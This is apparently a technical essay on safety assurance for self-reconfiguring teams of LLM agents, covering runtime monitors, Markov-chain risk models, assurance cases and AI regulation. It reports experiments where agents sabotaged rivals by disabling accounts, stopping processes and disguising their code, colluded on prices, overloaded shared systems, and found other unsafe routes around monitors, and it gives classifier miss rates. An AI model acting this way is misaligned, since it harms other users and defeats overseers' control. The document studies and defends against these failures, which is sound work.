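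Automatic checks catch only some of the errors made in translating policies into rules. VIGIL rejects a rule that refers to actions or arguments missing from the run, but it accepted a faulty translation of a policy that restricted *bulk* changes to a calendar. The translated rule restricted all changes, so VIGIL raised a false alarm when an agent moved a single appointment. In ContrAgent, a model translates each formula back into ordinary language so that a person can compare it with the original. ContrAgent also checks whether the rules contradict one another.

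The policy itself may be incomplete. Li and colleagues checked 216 runs with published skills and confirmed 34 violations. In one case, a workflow from NVIDIA set no limit on retries, and the agent kept submitting expensive computing jobs after each failure. In another, an agent combined three software-testing skills from the security firm Trail of Bits. Using them together created a requirement that their documents did not explicitly state. A team that creates agents at runtime will often combine skills in ways that no skill author considered.

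A person may not have time to review new rules for a new Helper. The gate can instead apply all of the Coder's rules to the Helper and let the Coder add prohibitions. As with attenuation, an added prohibition can only reduce what the Helper may do, so a mistake in it cannot permit a forbidden action, though it can make the Helper's task impossible.

### The effect of blocking on the task and the team

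Blocking an unsafe action doesn't ensure that the agent finds a safe one. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes a study on τ-bench in which a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. The survey calls this loss the "verifier tax". The finding comes from a single study, and the results for Agent-C and ContrAgent suggest that the loss depends heavily on how the monitor responds to an unsafe action.

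Xiao and colleagues compared four arrangements on SOPBench, a benchmark of customer-service procedures, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent.

| Arrangement | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 91% | 32% |
| Rules in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| A second model judges each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

The model-based methods refused many permitted tasks, and rules in the prompt worked less well as their number grew. The agent completed 87% of permitted tasks with one or two rules, but 18% with ten or more. ContrAgent blocks only calls that break a rule, then sends the agent a message that can name the missing step, such as checking the refund policy first. The message helps only if the agent uses it. On the healthcare tasks, success fell from 90% to 83% because the agent didn't try again after a block, although it could have.

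In a team, one blocked action can also stop agents that have done nothing wrong. Suppose the monitor halts the TestRunner because it tried to read a password file. The Committer is then left waiting for a test result that will never arrive. If the TestRunner had also locked the login directory, the Coder and its Helpers cannot continue either. A ZipperGen plan doesn't prevent this, because its guarantee assumes that every action returns a result.

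The monitor should therefore return an explicit refusal that the plan includes as a possible result of the action. If the monitor halts an agent completely, ordinary code has to free the agent's locks, recover its unspent budget and notify every agent that is waiting for it. Requests for human approval also need a time limit, since one unanswered request could hold up the whole release. The four systems' published tests record whether the monitored agent completes its own task, but not how long other agents wait for it.

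## Estimating the risk of failure while the structure changes

A monitor can block every merge that comes before a passing test, but the merged fix may still contain a security hole that the tests and the scan missed. No rule about the team's structure can prevent this, because language models write the fix and search it for holes. A team that had to be certain of every fix could never merge anything, so a realistic requirement sets a limit, such as "at most 2% of tasks end in an unsafe merge", where an unsafe merge is one that passed every check but contains a serious fault. To check such a requirement, an engineer needs a probabilistic model.

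### A Markov chain for one bug fix

A *Markov chain* consists of states and the probability of each step from one state to another. With invented numbers, the release team's work on one bug might look like this:

| State | Next state |
|---|---|
| Writing | Testing (100%) |
| Testing | Writing (30%), Scanning (70%) |
| Scanning | Writing (10%), Safe merge (89%), Unsafe merge (1%) |
| Safe merge | None, the task is over |
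| Unsafe merge | None, the task is over |

Let u be the probability that a task now in Writing ends in an unsafe merge, and s the same probability for a task in Scanning. Writing always leads to Testing, so u applies there too. The table gives two equations:

u = 0.3u + 0.7s

s = 0.1u + 0.01

The first equation simplifies to s = u. The second then becomes 0.9u = 0.01, so u is 1/90, or about 1.1%. This is slightly more than the 1% risk of a single scan, because the team scans a rejected patch again after rewriting it. The test failure rate changes how long a task takes but has no effect on u. In general, u = q/(1 − r), where q is the probability that a scan leads to an unsafe merge and r is the probability that the scanner sends the patch back.

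For larger chains, the same calculation requires matrices. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026), which fits Markov chains to agents' traces, gives the probability of eventual success as e(I − Q)⁻¹R. Q contains the probabilities of steps between unfinished states, R contains the probabilities of steps from those states to success, I is the identity matrix, and e selects the starting state.

A Markov chain assumes that the next step depends only on the current state. The chain above therefore treats a patch on its sixth test like a patch on its first, although a bug that the Coder has failed to fix five times is probably harder than average. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* checks the assumption by comparing the chain with one in which the next step also depends on the previous state. On 15 sets of synthetic traces with this added dependence, the check rejected the simple chain every time, while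 a check based only on the number of steps in successful runs never did. The paper has not yet applied the method to raw traces of real agents.

A *Markov decision process* also includes choices whose probabilities are not specified. Suppose the Orchestrator can order a quick scan, which sends back 4% of patches and leads to an unsafe merge in 3% of cases. If it always orders the quick scan, u is 0.03/0.96, or 3.1%. The probability of an unsafe merge therefore lies between 1.1% and 3.1%, depending on the Orchestrator's choices. The upper figure matters for safety because the probability cannot exceed it, whatever the Orchestrator chooses.

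### Checking the model again during the run

The probabilities in such a model may be wrong from the start or become wrong later. In *runtime quantitative verification*, software keeps estimating them from observations and rechecks the requirements with the new values. *Self-Adaptive Software Needs Quantitative Verification at Runtime* (Calinescu, Ghezzi and colleagues, 2012) explains the method with a medical-assistance system. The system sends patient data to an analysis service, and 12% of successful analyses lead to a call to an alarm service. The system is required to keep the share of analyses followed by a failed alarm to at most 0.5%.

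If the analysis service fails in 0.15% of calls and the alarm service in 4%, the probability is 0.9985 × 0.12 × 0.04, or 0.48%, so the system narrowly meets the requirement. If monitoring shows that the alarm service now fails in 4.2% of calls, the probability rises to 0.503% and the system no longer meets the requirement. The planning step of the adaptation loop then searches for another alarm service that brings the probability back below the limit.

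The model can also give an early warning. Patients can trigger alarms themselves, and when one of those alarms fails, the estimated failure rate of the service rises. The check may then predict a violation of the rule about analyses before any alarm that follows an analysis has failed.

Rechecking can be very fast because a program can work out the formula before the run and then only insert new numbers. *Self-Adaptive Software Needs Quantitative Verification at Runtime* also describes a technique that reuses results for unaffected parts of a model, which reduced checking time by up to two orders of magnitude. But each formula applies to only one set of states and steps. If the release team gains a second scanner, q/(1 − r) is no longer the right formula, even if q and r are accurate.

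New observations also have to be weighed against the original estimate. Gerasimou and Zhao (2026), in *Leveraging System-Level Observations to Inform Bayesian Learning of Model Parameters*, give the standard rule:

new estimate = (n₀ × p₀ + k) / (n₀ + n)

Here p₀ is the original estimate, n₀ is the number of observations it counts for, and k is the number of times the step occurred in n new observations. Suppose an engineer estimates q at 1%, and 12 of the next 300 scans lead to an unsafe merge. If the original estimate counts for 100 scans, q rises to 3.25% and u to 3.6%, which violates the 2% requirement. If it counts for 1,000 scans, the same observations raise q to only 1.7% and u to 1.9%, which still meets the requirement.

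Engineers often know how reliable a whole system is without knowing the probability of each step. Gerasimou and Zhao's tool, EPIK, searches for step probabilities that reproduce the known overall figures. The release team has a further difficulty because an unsafe merge may go undetected for weeks, and it counts as safe during that time.

### AgentGuard

*AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) applies this approach to language-model agents. It observes an agent's inputs and outputs and learns a Markov decision process from them. The developer defines the states, actions and queries in a configuration file. For RepairAgent, an agent that fixes bugs with 14 tools, the states include "Collect information" and "Try to fix the bug", and each action is a tool call. AgentGuard records each transition and updates the probabilities from the observed frequencies. The model checker Storm then recalculates figures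 such as the highest probability of a successful fix and the lowest expected number of cycles to completion. A bad result can alert a person or trigger an automatic response.

Both figures assume that the agent makes the best possible choices, so a safety alarm should use the highest probability of failure instead. In the release team's decision process, the lowest probability of an unsafe merge is 1.1%, which meets the 2% requirement. If the Orchestrator always orders the quick scan, the real probability is 3.1%, and an alarm based on the lowest probability would miss this.

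AgentGuard is a proof of concept. Koohestani reports no measurements of its accuracy or overhead and leaves systems with several agents to future work. AgentGuard's successor, *TriCEGAR* (Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues, 2026), removes the need to define states by hand. A decision tree groups snapshots of the agent's variables by questions such as "Have the tests passed?", and the program picks the questions that best predict the next tool call. In a trial with 1,000 normal and 1,000 abnormal traces of file operations, TriCEGAR detected unusual trace lengths and unusual ratios of reads to writes, but it raised many false alarms about the ratios.

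TriCEGAR assigns zero probability to every transition missing from its log. This helps it detect unusual behaviour, but it makes a failure that has never happened look impossible.

### ProbGuard

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *ProbGuard*, use a Markov chain to warn of a violation before it happens. One of their examples is a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. ProbGuard works in four steps:

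1. **Abstraction.** An expert chooses yes-or-no questions, here whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether the time limit has passed. Each combination of answers is a state, so three questions give at most eight states.
2. **Learning.** Before deployment, ProbGuard counts the transitions in recorded runs. It adds one to the count of every transition that the expert's rules allow, so a possible transition that never occurred still gets a small probability.
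3. **Query.** During a run, the model checker PRISM calculates the probability that the robot will never reach an unsafe state from its current one.
4. **Intervention.** If this probability is below a threshold, ProbGuard either stops the robot or adds a warning to the model's prompt. With a threshold of 0.9, for example, a probability of 0.86 triggers an intervention.

In the household tests, GPT-4o mini controlled a simulated robot, and each chain came from 30 recorded runs.

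| Intervention | Threshold | Unsafe outcomes | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warning in the prompt | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

Stopping at 0.9 prevented nearly all unsafe outcomes, but the robot completed only about a tenth of its tasks. The warning reduced unsafe outcomes by about two thirds while preserving most task completions. Whether a 14% risk is acceptable depends on the harm, and it isn't acceptable for a kitchen fire.

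Wang, Wei and colleagues also tested ProbGuard on Apollo, a self-driving system that doesn't use a language model. ProbGuard gave a warning before every violation in seven scenarios. At a threshold of 0.3, it raised no false alarms, and its warnings came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds before the violation. At 0.7, the earliest warning came 38.66 seconds before, but the false alarm rate was 100%, so ProbGuard did no better than a monitor that always raises an alarm.

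ProbGuard adds little overhead. A query takes about 430 milliseconds, but calculating the answer for every state in advance reduces the delay to less than 50 milliseconds for up to 32 states. In the driving tests, the delay was about 100 milliseconds.

The predicted probabilities are uncertain. According to the paper's analysis, a household chain needs between 530 and 100,000 runs to give a result within ten percentage points of the true one with 95% confidence. The experiments used 30, so although they show that the warnings can be useful, they don't establish that a predicted probability of 86% is accurate. ProbGuard also doesn't update its chain after deployment. If the robot gets a new tool or a second robot joins it, the predictions are still based on the old arrangement.

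### What 300 clean runs support

The effect of a changed structure is easiest to calculate for the simplest evidence, a series of runs without any failure. If each run fails with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of n clean runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. After 300 clean runs, the release team can claim a failure rate of at most about 1%. It needs 3,000 clean runs to claim at most about 0.1%.

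The runs must be independent. Suppose the provider of the team's model uses a faulty version on one day in ten, and 20% of merges are unsafe on those days and none on other days. The long-run failure rate is 2%. If the team does all 300 runs on a single day, there is a 90% chance that the version is not faulty and every run is clean. With independent runs, the chance that all 300 are clean would be 0.98³⁰⁰, or about 0.2%. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* proves that, in general, shared conditions that affect the success rate make an unbroken series of successes more likely than the usual formula implies.

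The next run must also come from the same distribution as the earlier ones, and a reconfiguration can break this condition immediately. Suppose the five original agents complete 300 clean runs, and the Coder then starts dividing its work between a login Helper and a billing Helper. The Helpers' changes may each pass the tests separately but open a security hole when combined. This failure could not occur in the first 300 runs, so those runs give no evidence of how often it will. If one task in ten now uses Helpers, the data are compatible with an overall failure rate as high as 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 100%, or 10.9%.

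Combining new observations with old ones can hide the problem. If 3 of the first 30 tasks with Helpers end in an unsafe merge, the new arrangement has an observed failure rate of 10%. A program that counts all 330 tasks together reports 0.9%, so the team appears to meet its requirement.

The model could include the structure in its states, for instance by recording the number of Helpers. Each structure would then have its own counts, but a new one would start with none. A structure that exists for only 20 tasks cannot support a bound below 14%, even if all 20 are clean. If a team creates a new structure for almost every task, separate counts are practically useless, so an engineer has to reuse evidence from other structures.

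### Reusing evidence after a change

**Pooling by role.** The team can treat all Helpers with the same model, instructions and tools as one kind of agent and combine their records. This can make estimates much more precise. In an example with ten sequences of data, *Bayesian Detection of Changepoints in Finite-State Markov Chains for Multiple Sequences* (2015) estimates that one transition probability is between 0.757 and 0.907 using the first sequence alone, and between 0.792 and 0.852 using all ten.

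Pooling assumes that the members of a role are interchangeable. If 280 clean tasks concerned the login code and 20 concerned the billing code, the pooled bound is 1%, but the bound from the billing tasks alone is 14%. The pooled bound is valid if future tasks come in the same proportions, but it is of little use for a week in which every bug is in the billing code.

**Composing estimates for each component.** An engineer can also measure the agents separately and calculate the risk for any team made from them. *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (2017) does this for an underwater vehicle, whose model combines one Markov model per sensor. Suppose 10% of the Coder's patches contain a security hole, and the tests and the scanner each miss 20% of holes. The risk per patch is then 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.4%. If the team adds a second scanner that also misses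 20%, the engineer can calculate the new risk, 0.08%, before the new team has done any work.

This multiplication assumes that the checks fail independently. If the TestRunner and the scanner use the same language model and overlook the same holes, the scanner adds nothing and the risk is 2%, five times the calculated figure. A second scanner with the same weakness wouldn't reduce the risk. The calculation also assumes that an agent performs equally well in every team. The scanner's miss rate comes from the old Coder's patches, and a new Coder may make mistakes that are harder to find.

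**Detecting changes.** Software can look for the point at which the data began to behave differently and discard everything before it. After each observation, the method in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) calculates the probability of each possible length of time since the last change. The method assumes that the probabilities before and after a change are unrelated. It also assumes that observations between two changes are independent and follow one distribution, as *Unsupervised Change Point Detection for heterogeneous sensor signals* (2023) points out.

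The gate already has the time of each reconfiguration and can start a new count from there. Change detection is more useful for changes that the gate cannot observe, such as an unannounced model update or a new kind of bug report. But it relies on observed failures, so it is slow when failures are rare. If the rate of unsafe merges rises from 1% to 5%, there is still a 36% chance that the next 20 merges are all safe.

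**Widening the bounds.** The team can give the old evidence less weight instead of discarding it, by lowering n₀ in Gerasimou and Zhao's rule. If 300 clean runs count as 30 after a reconfiguration, the upper bound rises from about 1% to about 10%, and the team needs 270 more clean runs to bring it back to about 1%. The team could discount the evidence less after replacing one Helper with an identical one than after adding a new kind of agent.

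The discount depends on knowing how closely the new structure resembles the old one, which cannot be learned from runs of the old structure alone. An engineer could estimate the resemblance from earlier reconfigurations by comparing failure rates before and after each one. This works only if the next change is like the previous ones, which is doubtful when a language model invents the changes.

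## Dividing assurance between prior approval, checks on each change, and monitoring

When a team of agents keeps changing, its record of clean runs soon loses value as evidence, so an engineer should verify as many properties as possible by other means. A workable rule is to check each property at the earliest stage when the information needed to decide it is available.

- **Prior approval** covers properties that hold under every permitted change, such as "a new agent has exactly one parent". Reviewers approve the gate's rules and the proof about them before the team starts work.
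- **The change check** covers properties that depend on the structure a change would produce, such as whether a new channel would let untrusted text bypass the Security scanner.
- **Monitoring** covers properties that depend on what the agents do, such as whether the tests passed on the version that the Committer is about to merge.

Earlier checks take less work because they are repeated less often. Reviewers read the proof about spawning once, whereas a monitor has to examine every action. Refusing something early also means there is nothing to undo.

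Many requirements need more than one stage. For example, keeping customer records off a public forum requires both a gate that separates the right to read the records from the right to post on the forum and a monitor that covers the whole team of agents.

Later stages should also test the assumptions of earlier ones. The proof that only the Committer can merge assumes that no other agent has the password. A monitor can compare the code server's log with the Committer's recorded actions and raise an alarm if they differ.

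### One request through all three stages

Before release, reviewers approve the gate's rules. Their proof shows that every new agent starts with a connection to the monitor and gets only the rights and budget that its parent passes on. It also shows that every merge must pass through the monitor.

During the release, the Coder finds a billing bug that appears only with an old version of a date library. It has 30 units left and requests a Helper with 15 of them, write access to the billing directory, a direct channel to the Committer, and a new tool for software packages. The tool can install packages from a public registry and publish new ones there. The gate compares the request with the current structure:

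1. The Coder has enough budget and may write in the billing directory, so the gate allows both.
2. The Coder may install packages but not publish them. The gate removes the publishing function.
3. Strangers write the descriptions of packages, so the gate marks the Helper as exposed to untrusted text. It therefore refuses the channel to the Committer.
4. The tool comes from the provider that the Coder's token names, and the monitor can interpret its "install" and "remove" calls. The gate accepts the narrowed request and creates the Helper.

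The Helper installs the old library, reproduces the bug and writes a fix. The result, version 41, passes the TestRunner's tests, and the Security scanner clears it. The Helper then removes the old library, which also rewrites the billing code's list of packages and so creates version 42. When the Committer tries to merge version 42, the monitor finds no test result for it, blocks the merge and returns a message that names the missing test. The TestRunner then tests version 42, which fails because removing the library also deleted a package that the billing code needs.

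| Stage | Information available | Information missing |
|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | The gate's rules | Which Helpers and tools the team would need |
| Change check | The current structure, the requested rights, the tool's declared functions | That removing a library would change the package list after the tests |
| Monitoring | A pass for version 41 and none for version 42 | Whether the tests cover every billing error |

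Prior approval alone would have left the team without the tool, because nobody had heard of it when the reviewers met. The monitor's rule about merges alone would not have stopped the Helper from publishing the company's code in a package, since publishing is not a merge. Even if version 42 had passed, the fix might still have charged some customers twice.

### Why approving each agent does not approve the group

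*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) warns that agents that are safe individually are not necessarily safe together. For example, agents built on similar models may all make the same mistake, and agents may reinforce one another's errors when they should be checking them. An organisation that simplified the change check by testing each kind of agent separately, then allowing any combination of approved agents, could miss these failures.

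An experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) shows how much a group's performance can differ from a single agent's. Four agents had to choose between two options, for example in hiring or buying property. The facts known to all four favoured the wrong option, while the facts favouring the right one were held by individual agents. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents chose correctly in about 85% of 400 episodes, but groups of the other models did so in only 17–36%. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time, so a test of single agents would have given every model a nearly perfect score.

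Anthropic had teams of 10 to 80 agents write a computer game for 12 hours. Larger teams also merged a smaller share of their proposed code changes, and the drop was steep for two older models. With 80 agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 proposed 876 changes and Claude Opus 4.6 proposed 980, most of which were neither merged nor closed. Newer models completed most of their changes, though several did so largely by keeping to their own files.

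Similar agents can also exhaust a shared resource, even if one agent behaving the same way might be only a nuisance. When Anthropic asked agents to get jobs through a system with limited capacity, the agents started background programs that sent requests 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

Checking the channels between agents doesn't rule out coordination either. In a pricing game, three to eight agents sold the same product, and each had to maximise its own profit. With a private channel, they had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any direct channel, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading the public listings. The gate therefore has to treat a public list that agents can both read and change as a channel.

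### Three agents with contradictory instructions

Anthropic's most striking experiment concerned a conflict that no review of a single agent could have found. Three copies of the same model ran in Claude Code, each on its own virtual machine. All three had to translate the same Python backend, which was on a fourth machine, but each had a different target language. At the start, each copy had no information about the others. Anthropic ran 120 episodes for each model and observed the copies for four hours per episode.

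All the models soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another. Agents disabled the others' user accounts and wrote programs that repeatedly found and stopped competing processes. Some disguised their code as another agent's. One Opus 4.6 agent planned to have its Rust version identify itself as the TypeScript version so that the rival's watchdog program would not stop it.

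Some episodes ended when one agent locked the others out, or when all but one gave up. In others, the agents negotiated a truce, in which they removed their harmful code, explained the contradiction and asked for a person to decide. Truces ended 98% of the episodes with Mythos 5, while most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were still unresolved after four hours. Some Mythos agents negotiated only after locking out their rivals. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents held a contest between the three versions, and the losers gave up their users' instructions.

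These figures show what approving each agent separately would miss, since all three instructions, including "Translate this program into Rust", are harmless on their own. A case from real use inspired the experiment, but Anthropic designed the conflict, so the figures don't show how often such conflicts happen in practice.

A change check could have prevented much of the damage. A gate that gives only one agent at a time the right to change the backend would have refused the second and third agents. Withholding the right to disable accounts would have prevented the lockouts. The gate could not have detected that the instructions contradicted each other, because it checks rights and channels, not what the instructions mean.

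A monitor might have detected that the work had stalled. Paduraru, Bouruc and Stefanescu (2026), in *A Trace-Based Assurance Framework for Agentic AI Orchestration*, propose adding up a team's unresolved subtasks, pending approvals and active retries. If the total doesn't fall over a set number of steps and the run hasn't ended, the monitor reports a lack of progress. They have not yet published tests of the method.

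### Delay, attention and late detection

The stage at which a check runs determines how often the team has to wait for it. If each check took two seconds, a release with 20 reconfigurations and 1,000 tool calls would spend 40 seconds on change checks. Monitoring every tool call would take more than half an hour.

Claude Code's auto mode shows how a monitor can save time. A language model classifier decides whether a tool call may go ahead. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reading files and editing files within the project don't require its approval. For other actions, a fast filter gives a yes-or-no answer, and only flagged actions go on to a slower stage that reasons about them. On 10,000 real tool calls, the filter alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the second stage reduced this to 0.4%. But on 52 dangerous actions from real sessions, adding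 the second stage raised the share that got through from 6.6% to 17%.

Asking a person instead quickly uses up their attention. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the requests are probably harmless, so this figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore paid 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks, and once in each session it replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the time early in a session, and about 5% after answering 50 or more prompts.

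The testers had less reason to be careful because they were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic was testing its own product. Still, the result fits how people configure the software, since a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips all permission prompts.

A person who had to approve every new Helper would therefore probably add little safety. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. Some of these rejections must be about quality rather than safety, but they suggest that people do read plans. The release team should have human reviewers check the gate's rules, the release plan and new kinds of agents, and leave routine requests to the gate.

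The faster agents act, the more they can do before a monitor detects a problem. If a monitor reads the logs every ten minutes, an agent that sends 30 requests a second can send 18,000 between readings. Auto mode reduces this delay by checking a task when an agent delegates it. The early check matters because the subagent receives its parent's instruction as if it came from the user, so a later check might treat an unauthorised task as authorised. Before the subagent's report goes back to the parent, the classifier also reviews everything the subagent did. If it finds a problem then, it can only add a warning, since the subagent has already acted.

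### Whether irreversible actions may rest on monitoring alone

Engineers can reverse most merges, but not the deletion of the only copy of a customer's data. A monitor that only reads logs does not protect against such an action, so the dispute is about monitors that can block it.

The argument for relying on a blocking monitor is that the realistic alternative is often worse. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Refusing to act without approval can cause permanent harm, for instance if attackers are already using a security hole and the only person who may approve the repair is asleep. Nobody can approve in advance a response to a situation nobody expected. *Runtime Certification* (Rushby, 2008) gives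 this as the main reason for monitoring adaptive systems, such as software that tries to keep a badly damaged aircraft under control.

The argument against is that a monitor will sometimes be wrong, and one mistake may be enough to cause serious harm. Auto mode let through 11% of the dangerous commands in the study with paid testers. Anthropic itself advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems, and there are some actions the classifier should never approve, such as sending secrets or private code to an outside service. A monitor's response can also do harm. In 1997, while the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903 were trying to recover from a sudden loss of control, software rejected the aircraft's actual rate of roll as implausible and reset the display system, which left the pilots without their instruments.

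Anthropic's study suggests that adding a routine prompt would catch few of the commands that auto mode misses. Auto mode missed 116 of the 1,053 commands, and the testers refused only 6 of those. Requiring approval from both auto mode and the testers would have reduced the share of missed commands from 11.0% to 10.4%.

A limit on the structure is a stronger second safeguard, because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing the danger. The gate can deny every agent the right to delete customer data, so that a person has to do it. For a release, ordinary code can offer the new version to 1% of customers for the first hour, which gives the monitor time to detect a fault before it reaches everyone. An urgent repair may not be able to wait an hour, so reviewers can approve an emergency procedure in advance and limit it to changes the team can undo.

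### Creating less structure

A team can also avoid some of these checks by using fewer agents. Anthropic's *Building agents* (October 2026) advises companies to consider moving the work of routers, planners and specialist subagents into the main agent, which can load instructions and tools as it needs them. In comparisons across several companies, a single agent with skills frequently produced better results than a design with subagents, often at lower cost and with less delay. One company used about a dozen specialist subagents for customer service, which slowed the service and made its tone inconsistent. Anthropic has found that companies often copy their organisation chart by giving each department its own subagent.

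The same guide recommends keeping subagents when a long context measurably harms the main agent's work, when tasks can run in parallel with fresh contexts, or when one agent struggles to choose among its tools or has conflicting instructions. It also describes subagents as effective for verification and for separating permissions.

If the release team followed this advice, the Coder would fix the login and billing code itself instead of starting two Helpers. The number of possible channels would fall from 42 to 20, and the gate would have no spawn requests to check. But the Coder would hold the rights to both directories at once, and any untrusted text it read could affect its work in both.

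Combining the Committer and the Coder would be a mistake, because the rule that the Coder cannot merge depends on their being separate. A reasonable test for keeping two agents separate is whether an invariant or a check relies on the boundary between them. If none does, the boundary adds work for the gate without adding safety.

Agents can also work in parallel without communicating. Anthropic had agents search open-source software for security holes, either independently, with each assigned a part of the code, or as a group of 45 that shared a forum. With Mythos Preview, the group found 266 holes using 27 million tokens, and the independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million. But about half of the group's finds were outside the code assigned to the independent agents. Within that code, the two methods used a similar number of tokens per find. Only 12 finds were common to both, so the group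 was still worth using because it found different holes.

### Assurance cases for a system that keeps changing

Someone has to record why a system is acceptable and which evidence supports that judgement. Traditional certification examines a system in its final form, which a team that reorganises itself never has. Rushby proposes to base certification on an *assurance case*, a document that sets out claims about a system, the evidence for them, and the argument that connects the two. Ideally, parts of the argument take the form of theorems:

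A₁, …, Aₙ, S ⊢ R

This means that if assumptions A₁ to Aₙ hold, the design S satisfies the requirement R. Once engineers have written the assumptions down, software can monitor many of them during operation. If one fails, the engineers can tell which claims are no longer supported.

For the release team, R might be "no untested version reaches customers", and S would be the gate's rules and the Committer's code. Three assumptions are that every merge goes through the monitor, that a version number always refers to the same code, and that a reported pass comes from a real test run. Ordinary code can check the first two continuously. It can check the third if it runs the tests itself and records the result, instead of relying on the TestRunner's report.

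Rushby argues that the properties to monitor should come from safety claims about the whole system. In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped although there was plenty of fuel on board. The computer in charge gave the correct commands, but because of a known fault, they never reached the fuel pumps. The computer's requirements were faulty, so checking it against them would not have revealed the problem, but monitoring for a minimum amount of fuel in the tanks that feed the engines could have. Likewise, a rule about the whole system could reveal when agents that each pass their own tests choose the wrong option together.

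Some assumptions are impossible to monitor directly. In another incident in 2005, a Boeing 777 behaved erratically because a restart procedure assumed that at most one accelerometer was faulty, and two were. Software can't always tell that a sensor is faulty, so it can't always check this assumption. Rushby also suggests comparing a system's behaviour in operation with its behaviour during testing. This would probably cause many false alarms with language models, because they can do the same task in many ways.

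In Rushby's proposal, runtime evidence supplements prior assurance. *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (journal version 2018), the paper with the underwater vehicle, presents ENTRUST, a method that puts this division into practice. Before deployment, engineers verify the software that controls adaptation and write an assurance case with gaps for facts they can't yet know. During operation, the controller selects a new configuration, checks it with a probabilistic model, and fills the gaps with the results, so the case always refers to the current configuration.

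The vehicle's controller chooses among known settings, such as its speed and which sensors to switch on. An agent team can use the same method for prepared changes. When the gate adds a second Security scanner of an approved kind, it can insert the results of its checks into the existing argument. A new kind of agent may need a new argument, and a person should review that argument, especially if a language model wrote it.

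### Regulation that approves changes in advance

Regulators of AI products face a similar problem, because a product may change after they have approved it. The EU's AI Act requires a conformity assessment for high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants, and a new assessment after a *substantial modification*. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains that a modification is substantial if it was not foreseen or planned in the first assessment and either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. According to the European Commission's *Recital 128*, changes in a system that continues to learn don't count as substantial if its provider determined them in advance and assessed them during the conformity assessment.

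The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses *predetermined change control plans* for medical devices that contain AI. Its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and their expected effects. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new application for each one.

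Both systems approve a range of changes instead of a single fixed product, much as the release team's reviewers approve the gate's rules. The FDA's plan is closer to the division in this section because it includes the test that each change must pass. For an agent team, the plan's description would list the permitted kinds of agents and tools, and its testing methods would include the gate's checks. A provider could put the same material into a European conformity assessment. It is uncertain how much freedom this would give, because CERRE says that new external tools and changes to the software around a model may affect compliance, and the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modifications in June 2026.

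The AI Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after they enter the market. Where relevant, this monitoring should cover the systems' interactions with other AI systems, according to the European Commission's *Recital 155*. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed many of the duties for high-risk systems. The National Law Review reports that these duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as employment, education and law enforcement. For AI in products such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028, a delay of 12 months. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans, according to *Article 72 post market monitoring by providers*.

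Approving each product's changes separately has the same weakness as approving each agent separately. CERRE describes a hospital with several AI systems from different companies, each with its own conformity assessment. One estimates a patient's risk before surgery. Another uses that estimate to advise on anaesthesia, and a third uses it to decide how sensitive the alarms should be after the operation. The company that makes the first system then updates it with data from more patients, under a plan that its assessment already covers. The estimates become more accurate for elderly patients, but the other two systems were tested with the old estimates. The alarms may now miss patients whose condition is getting worse, although nobody has changed the alarm system and no single update counts as a substantial modification.

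The combined system could be checked before the update by running the alarm system on the new estimates, but someone would have to be responsible for the combination. Responsibility is even less clear when an agent changes its own role. In CERRE's example, a general-purpose agent connected to an organisation's information systems might begin doing high-risk work that nobody deployed it to do. The Act assigns duties to whoever changes a system's intended purpose, but in this case no person or company has chosen to change it.
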